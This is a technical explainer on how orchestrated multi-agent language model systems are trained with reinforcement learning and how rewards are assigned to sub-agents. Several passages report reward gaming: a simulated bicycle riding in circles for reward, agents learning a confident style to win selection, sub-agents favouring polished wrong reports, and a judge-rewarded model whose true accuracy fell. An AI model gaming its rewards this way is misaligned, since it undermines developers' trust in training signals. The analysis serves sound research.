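# Rewarding each sub-agent when training multi-agent language model systems: whether it helps, and how it goes wrong

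## How an orchestrated system is trained, and where rewards can be attached

In an orchestrated multi-agent system, several instances of a language model work on one task. One instance, the orchestrator, splits the task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent, and combines the results into an answer. Each sub-agent is another model instance that works on its part separately. Developers build these systems mostly for jobs that strain a single model, such as answering a question that takes hundreds of web searches or compiling a table of facts about fifty companies. The sub-agents can work at the same time. Each also keeps its own search history, so the orchestrator reads a short report instead of the full log.

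An off-the-shelf model can play both roles from written instructions alone, but it tends to play them better after training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the grader scores only the final answer, which gives an outcome reward. This measures what the developer cares about, but it gives a single score to the work of perhaps a dozen agents. An obvious remedy is a branch reward, which scores each branch separately. A branch is everything one sub-agent does between receiving its instructions and returning its sub-result. Researchers disagree about how much branch rewards help, and some ways of computing them can train sub-agents to produce work that looks right by itself but spoils the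 final answer.

### One training run

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical training loop for web research. A run starts with a question whose answer the developers already have. The orchestrator either looks something up itself or delegates. When it delegates, it writes each sub-agent a brief with a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open. The sub-agent works from that brief in its own context, without the orchestrator's full history. It searches, reads pages, and writes up its findings with citations and a note of what remains uncertain. The orchestrator waits until every sub-agent in the batch has finished, reads their findings, then delegates again or writes the final answer. A separate grading model compares that answer with the reference answer and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

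Training then updates the weights. In this system, the orchestrator and the sub-agents share one set of weights but receive different instructions, so each update changes both. The model is trained only on text it wrote. Web pages returned by a search stay in the context, but the model is not trained to reproduce them.

Many projects update less than this. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey with a pool of 84 papers and systems, describes frozen sub-agents with a trainable orchestrator as the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice. *E³-Orch* (2026) and *DynaFlow* (2026) both use it and treat the sub-agents as part of the environment, like a search engine, although *DynaFlow*'s orchestrator learns by imitating a teacher model's successful runs. Wu and colleagues object that this creates a mismatch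 if one set of weights will play both roles, because the orchestrator trains with an old frozen copy as its sub-agents but is deployed with the new one. While the sub-agents stay frozen, a branch reward can only teach the orchestrator to use them differently, because the sub-agents themselves don't change.

### Policy gradient and advantage

The update is usually some form of policy gradient. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy gradient adjusts the weights to make the tokens in an attempt more or less likely. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus a baseline. Without a baseline, training a model that already succeeds nine times in ten would reinforce almost every attempt, including sloppy successes as much as good ones.

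Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward and use the prediction as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the model in training, so it costs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which drops the second network. The model attempts the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

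$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. Wu and colleagues use a related algorithm with essentially the same formula and four attempts per question. Suppose a task needs three branches to all be right, and four attempts go as follows.

| Attempt | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Reward | Advantage |
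|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | right | right | right | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of plus and minus one. Training makes everything in attempts 1 and 3 more likely and everything in attempts 2 and 4 less likely. Had only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the task from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by saving samples with nonzero advantages and updating the model only when they fill a batch.

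### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The direct extension to a team gives every token of every agent the same advantage, a training rule called "shared reward" here. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train a system in which an orchestrator sends out up to ten sub-agents at a time to fill in tables.

In the table of four attempts, branches 1 and 2 were right in attempt 2, and branches 2 and 3 were right in attempt 4, yet each of these correct branches received −1. Such cases are common. If each branch is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the team succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. When one branch is right, the other two are both right 64% of the time. In the remaining 36% of cases, the correct branch goes unrewarded, and if another attempt in the group succeeded,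 training makes the correct work less likely.

With enough runs, training still favours the correct behaviour, because a correct branch earns 0.64 on average and an incorrect one earns nothing. But this can take many runs, and the number rises quickly as the team grows. With ten branches at the same reliability, the team succeeds about 11% of the time and a correct branch goes unrewarded in 87% of cases. Nearly two-thirds of groups of four attempts contain no success, so they provide no training signal.

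Work on multi-agent learning outside language models gives the same picture in more general terms. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of one agent's gradient estimate into a part from the agent's own choices and a part from everyone else's:

$$\text{Var} \approx \sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + (N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$$

With $N$ agents the second term soon dominates, and holding the error constant requires a batch of attempts that grows with the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a toy example, which it calls somewhat artificial, where each agent has two possible actions and the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and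 Ng, 2005) proves that algorithms that learn only from a global reward need, in the worst case, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents, while for some algorithms with access to local rewards the number grows only logarithmically. This is about as strong a case for branch rewards as theory offers, but it assumes that suitable local rewards exist, and for a sub-agent writing a research report, someone has to design them.

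Slow training matters because attempts take a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues used about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Generating the attempts took up nearly 90% of each training step.

Real orchestrators can recover from more errors than the three-branch arithmetic implies. They can delegate the same point twice, or notice that a sub-result looks odd and check it. This helps protect good branches from being penalized for bad ones, but a misleading sub-result can then get a positive advantage because the orchestrator caught the mistake and the team succeeded. A sub-agent that contributes nothing can also get a positive advantage when the team succeeds, which Zhang calls free-riding. Credit assignment means working out which agent or step deserves the reward or the blame, and a shared reward doesn't do this.

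There is some direct evidence that sharing a reward does damage. Wu and colleagues trained a system with a shared reward and had a grading model label its sub-results. The proportion labelled helpful fell from 27.1% before training to 21.2% after, while the proportion labelled harmful rose from 12.9% to 13.8%. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, fell from 72.5% to 71.0%. The drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to the shared reward, since accuracy was slightly lower still, at 70.4%, when only the orchestrator was trained. The drop in helpful sub-results is better evidence, because it did not appear when the sub-agents stayed frozen.

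However, the shared reward worked for Xu and colleagues. Their score on WideSearch, a benchmark of table-filling tasks, rose from 31.2% for the untrained model in the same multi-agent setup to 40.0%. They chose the shared reward because they feared that a more elaborate scheme would invite reward gaming, where a model raises its training score without doing the intended task better. They concede that when a run fails, the training signal cannot distinguish a flawed division of the work from a sub-agent's mistake.

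### Two carmakers

For example, suppose a user asks which of two carmakers sold more cars in 2025. The orchestrator sends one sub-agent to find carmaker A's sales and another to find carmaker B's. The first returns A's worldwide sales, and the second returns B's domestic sales. Both figures are correct and well sourced, so a grader who looks at each one alone approves both, even though the comparison is wrong.

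Suppose A sold 4 million cars worldwide, including 1 million at home, and B sold 5 million worldwide, including 2 million at home. B sold more on either measure, but the orchestrator receives A's worldwide figure (4 million) and B's home figure (2 million), so it answers A. The fault lies in the instruction, which didn't specify a market and which neither branch wrote.

Under a shared reward, the orchestrator and both sub-agents receive the same negative advantage. The orchestrator deserves it, but the sub-agents did accurate research, and the update makes them slightly less likely to check and cite their sources. Over thousands of tasks, better-specified briefs would succeed more often and the orchestrator would presumably learn to write them, but the reward from a single failure doesn't show which agent was at fault.

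### Where else a reward can attach

Rewards can be attached to the final answer or at several other places. Zhang counts eight levels, from largest to smallest: the whole team, the orchestrator's decisions, roles, individual agents, turns, messages, tool calls and single tokens. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four places: the final answer, the branch, the step, and the orchestrator's division of the work.

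A reward for a single step is called a process reward, and such rewards were used before multi-agent training. *DeepSeekMath* tried them on single models solving mathematics problems. A second model scores each reasoning step, the training code normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. In a team, a step might be one search or one message. Process rewards arrive earlier and more often than an outcome reward, which is much of their appeal. They would not help in the carmaker case, because every search and page reading went fine.

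Feedback on a branch can also be used to train the orchestrator. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) does this because the reward for the final answer comes only after several sub-agents have run in sequence, each often for dozens of steps. A sub-agent's output provides an earlier signal about the decision to create that sub-agent and the brief it was given.

The orchestrator can also be rewarded for how it divides the work. In *E³-Orch* its reward combines task performance, the resources used in execution, and whether its plans are well formed and executable. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 likewise gave its orchestrator extra reward during part of training for running sub-agents in parallel and having them finish. The carmaker plan would score well on nearly all of these measures, because it is well formed and its two halves are executable, run in parallel and finish. Only the task performance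 part of the reward would reflect that something went wrong.

### Local grades and counterfactual credit

For branches, how a reward is computed matters more than where it attaches. A local grade uses a rule, a test or a model's judgement to score the branch's own output, for example on whether the sub-result answers the brief and whether the citations support it. Counterfactual credit instead measures the output's effect on the team's score, by taking the score with the branch's actual contribution and subtracting the score with that contribution removed or replaced.

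Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a separate survey devoted to credit assignment, gives the careful version of the second idea. Take some unit of a run, such as a message or a tool call. Restore the exact situation before it happened, let the run continue once with the real unit and once with a replacement, and average the difference in reward over many such pairs:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{replaced}}\right]$$

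Zhang argues that a judge's score or the plausibility of a step is only a proxy for this difference, and that we don't know whether it tracks the difference until someone checks it against real replacements. This applies even to well-informed graders. Wu and colleagues give their grading model the original question, the reference answer, the brief, the sub-result and the evidence behind it, but they still say that it judges how useful a sub-result looks as evidence and does not estimate its causal effect on the answer.

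In the carmaker example, the two kinds of branch reward give different results. A local grade gives both branches full marks, while counterfactual credit depends on what replaces each branch's result. If B's worldwide figure replaces its domestic one, the team compares 4 million with 5 million and gets the answer right, so B's branch gets a credit of 0 − 1, or −1. If A's domestic figure replaces its worldwide one, the team compares 1 million with 2 million and again gets the answer right, so A's branch also gets −1. If either figure is deleted instead, the orchestrator has no answer to give, assuming it declines to guess, so the score stays at 0 and the branch's credit is 0.

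A more natural replacement is a fresh attempt by the same sub-agent at the same brief. If that attempt is equally likely to report worldwide or domestic sales, the expected credit is −0.5 for each branch. This at least shows that something is wrong, which the local grade did not. It might even fix the fault by training sub-agents into a common habit, such as always reporting worldwide sales unless told otherwise. But it penalizes both branches, even though neither could know what the other would return.

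It also takes a lot of compute, since each replacement requires running the rest of the task again, and when the run involves live websites, the earlier situation often can't be restored exactly. Classical multi-agent learning has approximations that need less compute. One, COMA, estimates the team's average reward over the other actions an agent could have taken and uses that as the agent's baseline. Local grades need no reruns, which probably explains much of their popularity. Adding either kind of signal to an outcome reward can change the system's goal, and there are proofs about which additions leave it unchanged.

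The same subtraction works on the orchestrator's own decisions. Replacing the two vague briefs with briefs that ask for worldwide sales raises the team's score from 0 to 1, with the same sub-agents doing the same quality of work. The difference correctly attributes the failure to the briefs. *E³-Orch* does something close to this. It forks a run at an orchestration decision, lets the alternatives play out, and compares them on performance, cost and form. The fork is necessary because an ordinary run contains only the briefs that the orchestrator actually wrote, with no alternatives to compare them to.

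## Theory: branch rewards that leave the system's goal unchanged

An extra reward can speed up training but still do damage, because the behaviour that earns the most reward may no longer give the best final answers. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap included a stretch towards the goal, which earned reward again.

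### Potential-based shaping

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ, and rewards changes in the score. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If potential rises towards the goal, the bicycle gains reward as it approaches and loses the same amount as it retreats, so it gains no net reward by riding in a full circle.

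With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps are

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_{N-1})] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which behaviour is best. The final potential can affect it if episodes end in different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no true reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem.

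Suppose a grader scores a sub-agent's notes after each search, and that score serves as the potential. The notes score 0 at the start, 0.3 after one search and 0.7 after two, and then the sub-agent submits them. The extra rewards are +0.3 and +0.4, followed by −0.7 when the potential drops to zero at the end, so they sum to zero. The final deduction matters a lot for sub-agents because, if the developer leaves it out, the sub-agent keeps 0.7, which is a local grade of its finished notes.

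Rewards that add up to zero don't help under basic GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Their total is the same for every attempt at a question, so it disappears when the training code subtracts the group's average. They can help when the training rule credits each step only with the rewards that follow it. In the example, the rewards from the second search onwards are +0.4 and −0.7, which total −0.3. The second search therefore gets the final reward minus 0.3, the score that the notes already had before it, so the potential works as a baseline for that step. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the expected reward under the best policy from each state. This would make learning easy, but a developer who already knew it would have little need to train.

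### What carries over to several agents

In a team, the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do. Multi-agent theory therefore works with Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviours where no agent can do better by changing only its own. The carmaker example has at least two: both sub-agents always report worldwide sales, or both always report domestic sales. In either case, neither sub-agent can improve the answer by switching alone.

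Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards leave the set of equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive them. The proof holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. The same cancellation then lowers the remaining agent's return by its starting potential, whatever it does, so its best response stays the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends this to teams where each agent has its own potential, a natural arrangement if each branch has its own grader. It also proves a converse, that any extra reward without the potential form may change the equilibria of some game.

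The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium a team will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where the first agent chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a risky state. In the risky state, the two agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint behaviour 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. Under the bad potential, the agents settled for the safe 9. They didn't learn to mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium and no potential can make it one. Agents that instead received a bonus of 30 for entering the mismatched state, with nothing taken back afterwards, did learn to mismatch.

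A bad potential function can still lower a team's performance, but only by steering the team towards a worse equilibrium that the original task already had. This game had two actions per agent, and a language-model team will have far more equilibria.

Graders often change during training as well. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the potential can be revised, for instance from human feedback, without losing the guarantee, provided the training code evaluates each state's potential once, while the agent is in that state, and uses that value both on arrival and on departure. The theorem does not establish whether a changing potential makes learning faster or slower.

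### Difference rewards, COMA and Shapley shares

Potential-based shaping adds a grader's score to the reward without changing the system's goal. The methods in this part instead start from the team's actual reward and try to isolate one agent's effect on it, so they are forms of counterfactual credit.

The simplest of them is the difference reward, associated with David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work around 2000. Agent $i$ receives

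$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

where $G(a)$ is the team's reward for everyone's actual actions, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ actually did. Any change by agent $i$ that raises $D_i$ by some amount therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, comes from Foerster and colleagues (2018). It replaces the fixed default with an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely the agent was to do it:

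$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a'))$$

The critic $Q$ is a learned network that predicts the team's reward from the situation and all the agents' actions. The sum is easy to compute when an agent has ten possible moves. A sub-agent can write too many different reports to sum over, so a language-model version has to estimate the average from a few samples or from a model.

Difference rewards can overlap or leave gaps. If a task needs three branches and all are correct, removing any one of them costs the team 1, so three branches together receive credit of 3 for a reward of 1. If either of two correct branches would have been enough, removing one costs nothing and both receive 0. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that add up. It imagines the branches joining the team one at a time, records how much the score rises when each one joins,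 and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v(P_\sigma \text{ with } i) - v(P_\sigma)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of branches, σ runs through the $n!$ possible joining orders, and $P_\sigma$ is the group of branches that join before branch $i$ in that order. The value of $v$ for a group is the score when only that group's branches are present. If the task needs all three branches, the score rises only when the last one joins, and each branch is last in a third of the orders. If either of two branches is enough, the score rises when the first of the two joins.

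| Case | Team's reward | Cost of removing one branch | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct branches, and the task needs all of them | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two correct branches, and either would do | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Neither column is the true contribution. A score of 0 correctly tells a developer that dropping one of two duplicate branches won't lower the team's score. But if the developer drops both because each scored 0, the team fails. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that this problem is general: once agents interact, no set of fixed numbers, one per agent, adds up correctly for every subgroup. If two branches are worthless alone and worth 1 together, each number must be 0, yet the two must sum to 1. An agent's contribution therefore has to depend on which other agents are already there.

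### Why subtracting a baseline keeps the goal

For training, the credits don't have to add up. What matters is whether they push the weights in the direction that improves the team's result. Ben-Gal and Tong answer this with a lemma about systems where several agents write outputs, some mechanism turns the outputs into one answer, and only that answer earns a reward $G$. Agent $i$ trains on $G$ minus a baseline $B_i$. If the agent's own output has no influence on the expected value of the baseline, then

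$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_i\,(G - B_i)] = \nabla_{\theta_i} J$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the team's expected reward $J$ with respect to the agent's weights $\theta_i$, which is the direction training should follow. $\Psi_i$ is the direction that makes the agent's actual output more likely.

The proof depends on $\Psi_i$ averaging to zero. It does so because probabilities sum to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. Suppose a branch is right 80% of the time and has a single adjustable weight, its log-odds of being right. Then $\Psi_i$ is 0.2 after a right output and −0.8 after a wrong one, and its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying both values by the same baseline keeps the average at zero. If the baseline were larger after a wrong output than after a right one, the average would no longer be zero.

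The lemma covers difference rewards, because deleting a branch gives a baseline that doesn't depend on what the branch wrote. It also covers credit that compares a branch with fresh attempts by the same sub-agent, as long as the other branches' outputs stay fixed. A learned critic used as the baseline can predict the team's reward badly and still leave the expected gradient correct, provided it reads only the question, the briefs and the other branches' outputs. The original form of COMA also uses the critic to estimate the value of the agent's own action, so an inaccurate critic can push training in the wrong direction.

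A branch's baseline can use reports from parallel sub-agents, because they don't see each other's reports, but it can't use the orchestrator's final synthesis, because the orchestrator wrote that after reading the branch.

Ben-Gal and Tong show that Shapley shares leave the gradient unchanged if absent agents are averaged over their usual behaviour, but that this isn't guaranteed if absent agents are deleted. For example, suppose a task succeeds if either of two branches is right, and each is right 80% of the time. A branch that is right raises the team's chance of success from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2. Under deletion, its Shapley share is 1/2 when the other branch is also right and 1 when the other is wrong, or 0.6 on average. An incorrect branch gets 0, so the credit for being right is three times the real gain. If a task instead needs three branches to all be right, the same method gives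 a third of the real gain. When a sub-agent can divide its effort between a fact that another branch also covers and a fact that only it covers, this kind of credit therefore trains it to put too much effort into the duplicated fact.

### When a baseline helps

Shared reward already has the correct expected gradient. A contribution signal that keeps this gradient can therefore help only by lowering noise, so that each update depends less on luck. Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of an agent's gradient estimate into three parts:

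$$\underbrace{\text{tr Cov}\big(\Psi_i(\bar g - B^\star)\big)}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\omega_i(\beta - B^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_i\,\zeta^2\big]}_{\text{added noise}}$$

- The floor is the variance that remains with the best possible baseline, $B^\star$. It contains $\bar g$, the expected reward once all the agents have written their outputs.
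- The mismatch measures how far the signal's actual baseline, β, is from the best one. The weight $\omega_i$ is the squared length of $\Psi_i$, and $\bar\omega_i$ is its average for the question.
- The added noise, ζ, is any further randomness in the signal, such as which answer a router happened to pick or the error in an estimate.

A contribution signal has lower variance than shared reward exactly when its mismatch and added noise together are smaller.

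In the three-branch team, branch rewards may or may not improve on the shared reward. Deletion gives no improvement, because the team scores 0 when any one branch is missing. The baseline is therefore 0 and each branch's credit equals the shared reward, so a correct branch still gets no credit when another branch fails.

Comparing each branch with fresh attempts at the same brief looks more promising. If the other two branches are right, the baseline is the branch's own success rate. If either is wrong, the baseline and the credit are both 0, so the branch is no longer penalized for another branch's mistake. The table applies the formula to a branch with one adjustable weight and compares this credit with a shared reward minus the team's average success rate. The added noise is zero in both cases because the branches' outputs fully determine the result.

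| Chance that each branch is right | Floor | Mismatch, shared reward | Mismatch, fresh-attempt credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

At 50%, the fresh-attempt credit cuts the variance from 0.023 to 0.012. At 80%, it raises the variance from 0.031 to 0.043, even though it assigns blame more accurately. Wrong outputs are rare at 80%, but each one causes a large update because the push and the credit are both −0.8. The best baseline gives more weight to outputs that cause large pushes. Here it would be 0.2 when the other branches are right, well below the natural choice of 0.8. The numbers would be different in a real model with billions of weights, but the example shows why fairer credit doesn't necessarily speed up learning.

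Lower gradient noise is useful mainly because it allows larger updates. When the gradient is noisy, a large update can easily make the model worse, so the developer has to keep the learning rate low.

### Paying only the selected agent

Ben-Gal and Tong consider a system in which a router picks one of several agents' candidate answers. They prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer is picked, which they call winner-take-all, is biased. Each agent is trained to raise its own expected reward from being picked, and part of this reward comes at the expense of the other agents.

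In the example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Agent 1's contribution is the system's expected reward minus the expected reward of a system with only agent 2.

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team's expected reward | Winner-take-all reward to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
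| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing and receives 0.8. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1 does harm but receives 0, as it would if it had done none. In every row, winner-take-all gives agent 1 its contribution plus the reward that agent 2 loses because of it.

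Now suppose agent 1 learns to write in a more confident style, which raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9. When both answers are right, its reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the team's reward stays at 1. The training signal favours the confident style even though it doesn't raise the team's reward. The bias disappears if the router ignores what the candidates wrote, because an agent then can't affect its chance of selection.

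An orchestrator usually combines several reports, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But rewarding a sub-agent whenever the orchestrator cites its report would create much the same incentive. The sub-agent could get more reward by writing a report that is easy to cite, or one that makes another report look unnecessary.

### Tests on GSM8K

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with exact answers. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with its own role prompt and small set of trainable weights. The agents wrote answers separately, a router picked one, and training used only the grade of the picked answer. Untrained agents solved 51–61% of the problems.

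They first measured how noisy the updates were under different signals. The exact removal contribution gave 0.37 times the noise of shared reward, but computing it requires a grade for every answer, which isn't available during training. Their first estimate of it, from ordinary training data, gave 1.90 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 15.4 times after 150 updates. The estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each answer, and these probabilities become very small once the router is confident. This effect is the added-noise term in the formula. A second version avoided the division and reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of shared reward.

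But when they also divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the second version was 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. A developer with a standard GRPO pipeline therefore can't assume the improvement will carry over.

Lower noise didn't help in training with three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points under shared reward, 3.3 points under the quieter signal and 3.4 points under the noisier estimate. No signal was clearly better than the others, and all four predictions recorded about these runs failed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the quieter signal, so there was probably little to gain from reducing the noise.

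The case for contribution signals should be stronger in larger teams. With nine agents and a router that picks at random, an agent's answer reaches the grader one time in nine. The other eight times, its update under shared reward depends on another agent's answer. For one of the roles, the noise of a removal estimate relative to shared reward, measured before training, was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

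For the nine-agent test, each team contained identical copies of the same agents. The copies saw the same problems and the same rewards, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The estimate used agreement among the answers to predict which ones were correct. The main test covered three learning rates, with these average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

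| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy with the removal estimate beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵). At the highest learning rate in these comparisons, 4 of the 10 shared-reward copies ended more than five points below the untrained agent, and none of the removal copies did. With each signal at its best learning rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, though the interval is wide, from 0.1 to 20. At two higher learning rates, training with each of the three signals reduced accuracy on average.

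This is good evidence that less noise allows faster learning. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the nine agents never read each other's work and a random router leaves them nothing to coordinate. The removal estimate also didn't clearly beat winner-take-all (21 of 30 comparisons, p = 0.071). The random router had removed winner-take-all's bias, so the comparison couldn't show how much that bias hurts performance. In eight small artificial systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could compute gradients exactly, winner-take-all ended below shared reward every time. On GSM8K, their measurements were too imprecise to detect the bias.

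### Different rules for success and failure

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose handling successful and failed runs differently. After a successful run, each agent gets its Shapley share of the reward. To estimate the shares, the system replays the run with some agents replaced by a fixed baseline, such as an agent that does nothing. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ combinations for $n$ agents, so they suggest sampling a limited number of orders in which the agents could join. A judge then labels whether each of an agent's messages advances, opposes or is irrelevant to the agent's overall contribution, and the system uses these labels to divide the agent's credit among its messages.

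When a run fails, there is no reward to share, so a judge instead looks for the first message that made the run go wrong, and training pairs that message with a better alternative. Later messages that try to fix the problem can still receive positive labels. In the carmaker case, a good judge would blame the orchestrator's vague brief and neither sub-agent, a distinction that a shared reward can't make.

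Yang and colleagues report no experiments for the proposal, and some of the guarantees they claim do not hold. They state that an agent's message rewards always add up to its credit. But if an agent has credit of 0.5 and two messages with opposite labels, the messages get +0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 0. They also state that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing, but the Shapley share in the two-branch case is 1/2. Their binary search for the first error can miss it if an early mistake was repaired before a later one made the run fail.

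### Where this leaves local grades

A local grade depends on what the branch wrote, which a baseline must not depend on, so the lemma doesn't cover local grades. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers them only if they take potential form and include the final deduction, even when that deduction comes after the sub-agent has finished.

Even without a guarantee, a local grade can work well if it always ranks a branch's possible outputs in the same order as their effect on the team. But as teams grow, smaller grading errors can outweigh the outcome reward. In the three-branch team, being right raises the chance of success by 0.64. If a developer adds a local grade to the outcome reward, and the grader scores polished wrong reports 0.7 higher than plain right ones, a sub-agent choosing between the two earns more reward on average by being wrong. With ten branches at the same reliability,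 being right raises the chance of success by only about 0.13, so a grading error of 0.14 is enough to favor the wrong report. Local grades are most tempting in large teams, where shared reward is noisiest, but a small grading error can also do the most harm there.

The same grader is much safer to use in a branch's baseline. The baseline can include the grader's scores for the other branches, because the branch had no influence on them. Errors in these scores may make training noisier, but they don't change the team's goal.

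## Theory: how good local grades can produce a wrong whole

A team can fail even when the grader judges every branch correctly. The brief may have specified the wrong task, the sub-results may conflict, or there may be so many branches that at least one is often wrong. A better grader would not fix these failures, but it would help when a polished wrong report scores above a plain right one.

### Four causes

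Suppose a user asks a multi-agent system to plan a trip to a conference. An orchestrator assigns the flight, the hotel and the other parts to separate sub-agents, and a grader scores each sub-agent's report.

The grader may be wrong about a branch. The hotel sub-agent reports that a hotel has step-free access, but cites a page about another hotel with a similar name. A grader that doesn't open the link gives full marks. Training then makes such errors more frequent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model trained on maths with a judge model's scores as its reward. The scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

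A sub-agent may also give a correct answer to the wrong question. For example, the user may want a hotel near the conference venue when the brief asks for one near the city centre. If the sub-agent finds an excellent hotel in the centre, a grader that sees only the brief will rightly give it full marks. In other cases the brief is clear but the sub-agent misreads it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classes such errors as question misinterpretation, which covers mistakes about the entity, relation, constraint or wording in the question.

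Sub-results can each be right and still not fit together. The flight sub-agent might find the cheapest flight, which lands at 11 p.m., while the hotel sub-agent finds a hotel whose front desk closes at 10. As *Dittany* (2026) points out, several agents may also finish their assigned work and still leave part of the user's request unresolved, for example if no agent was told to arrange the transfer from the airport.

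*Global Coherence* (2026) describes a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a budget of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its runs and no single run was a mistake, but together they used about three times the budget. Showing the agents the running total didn't fix this.

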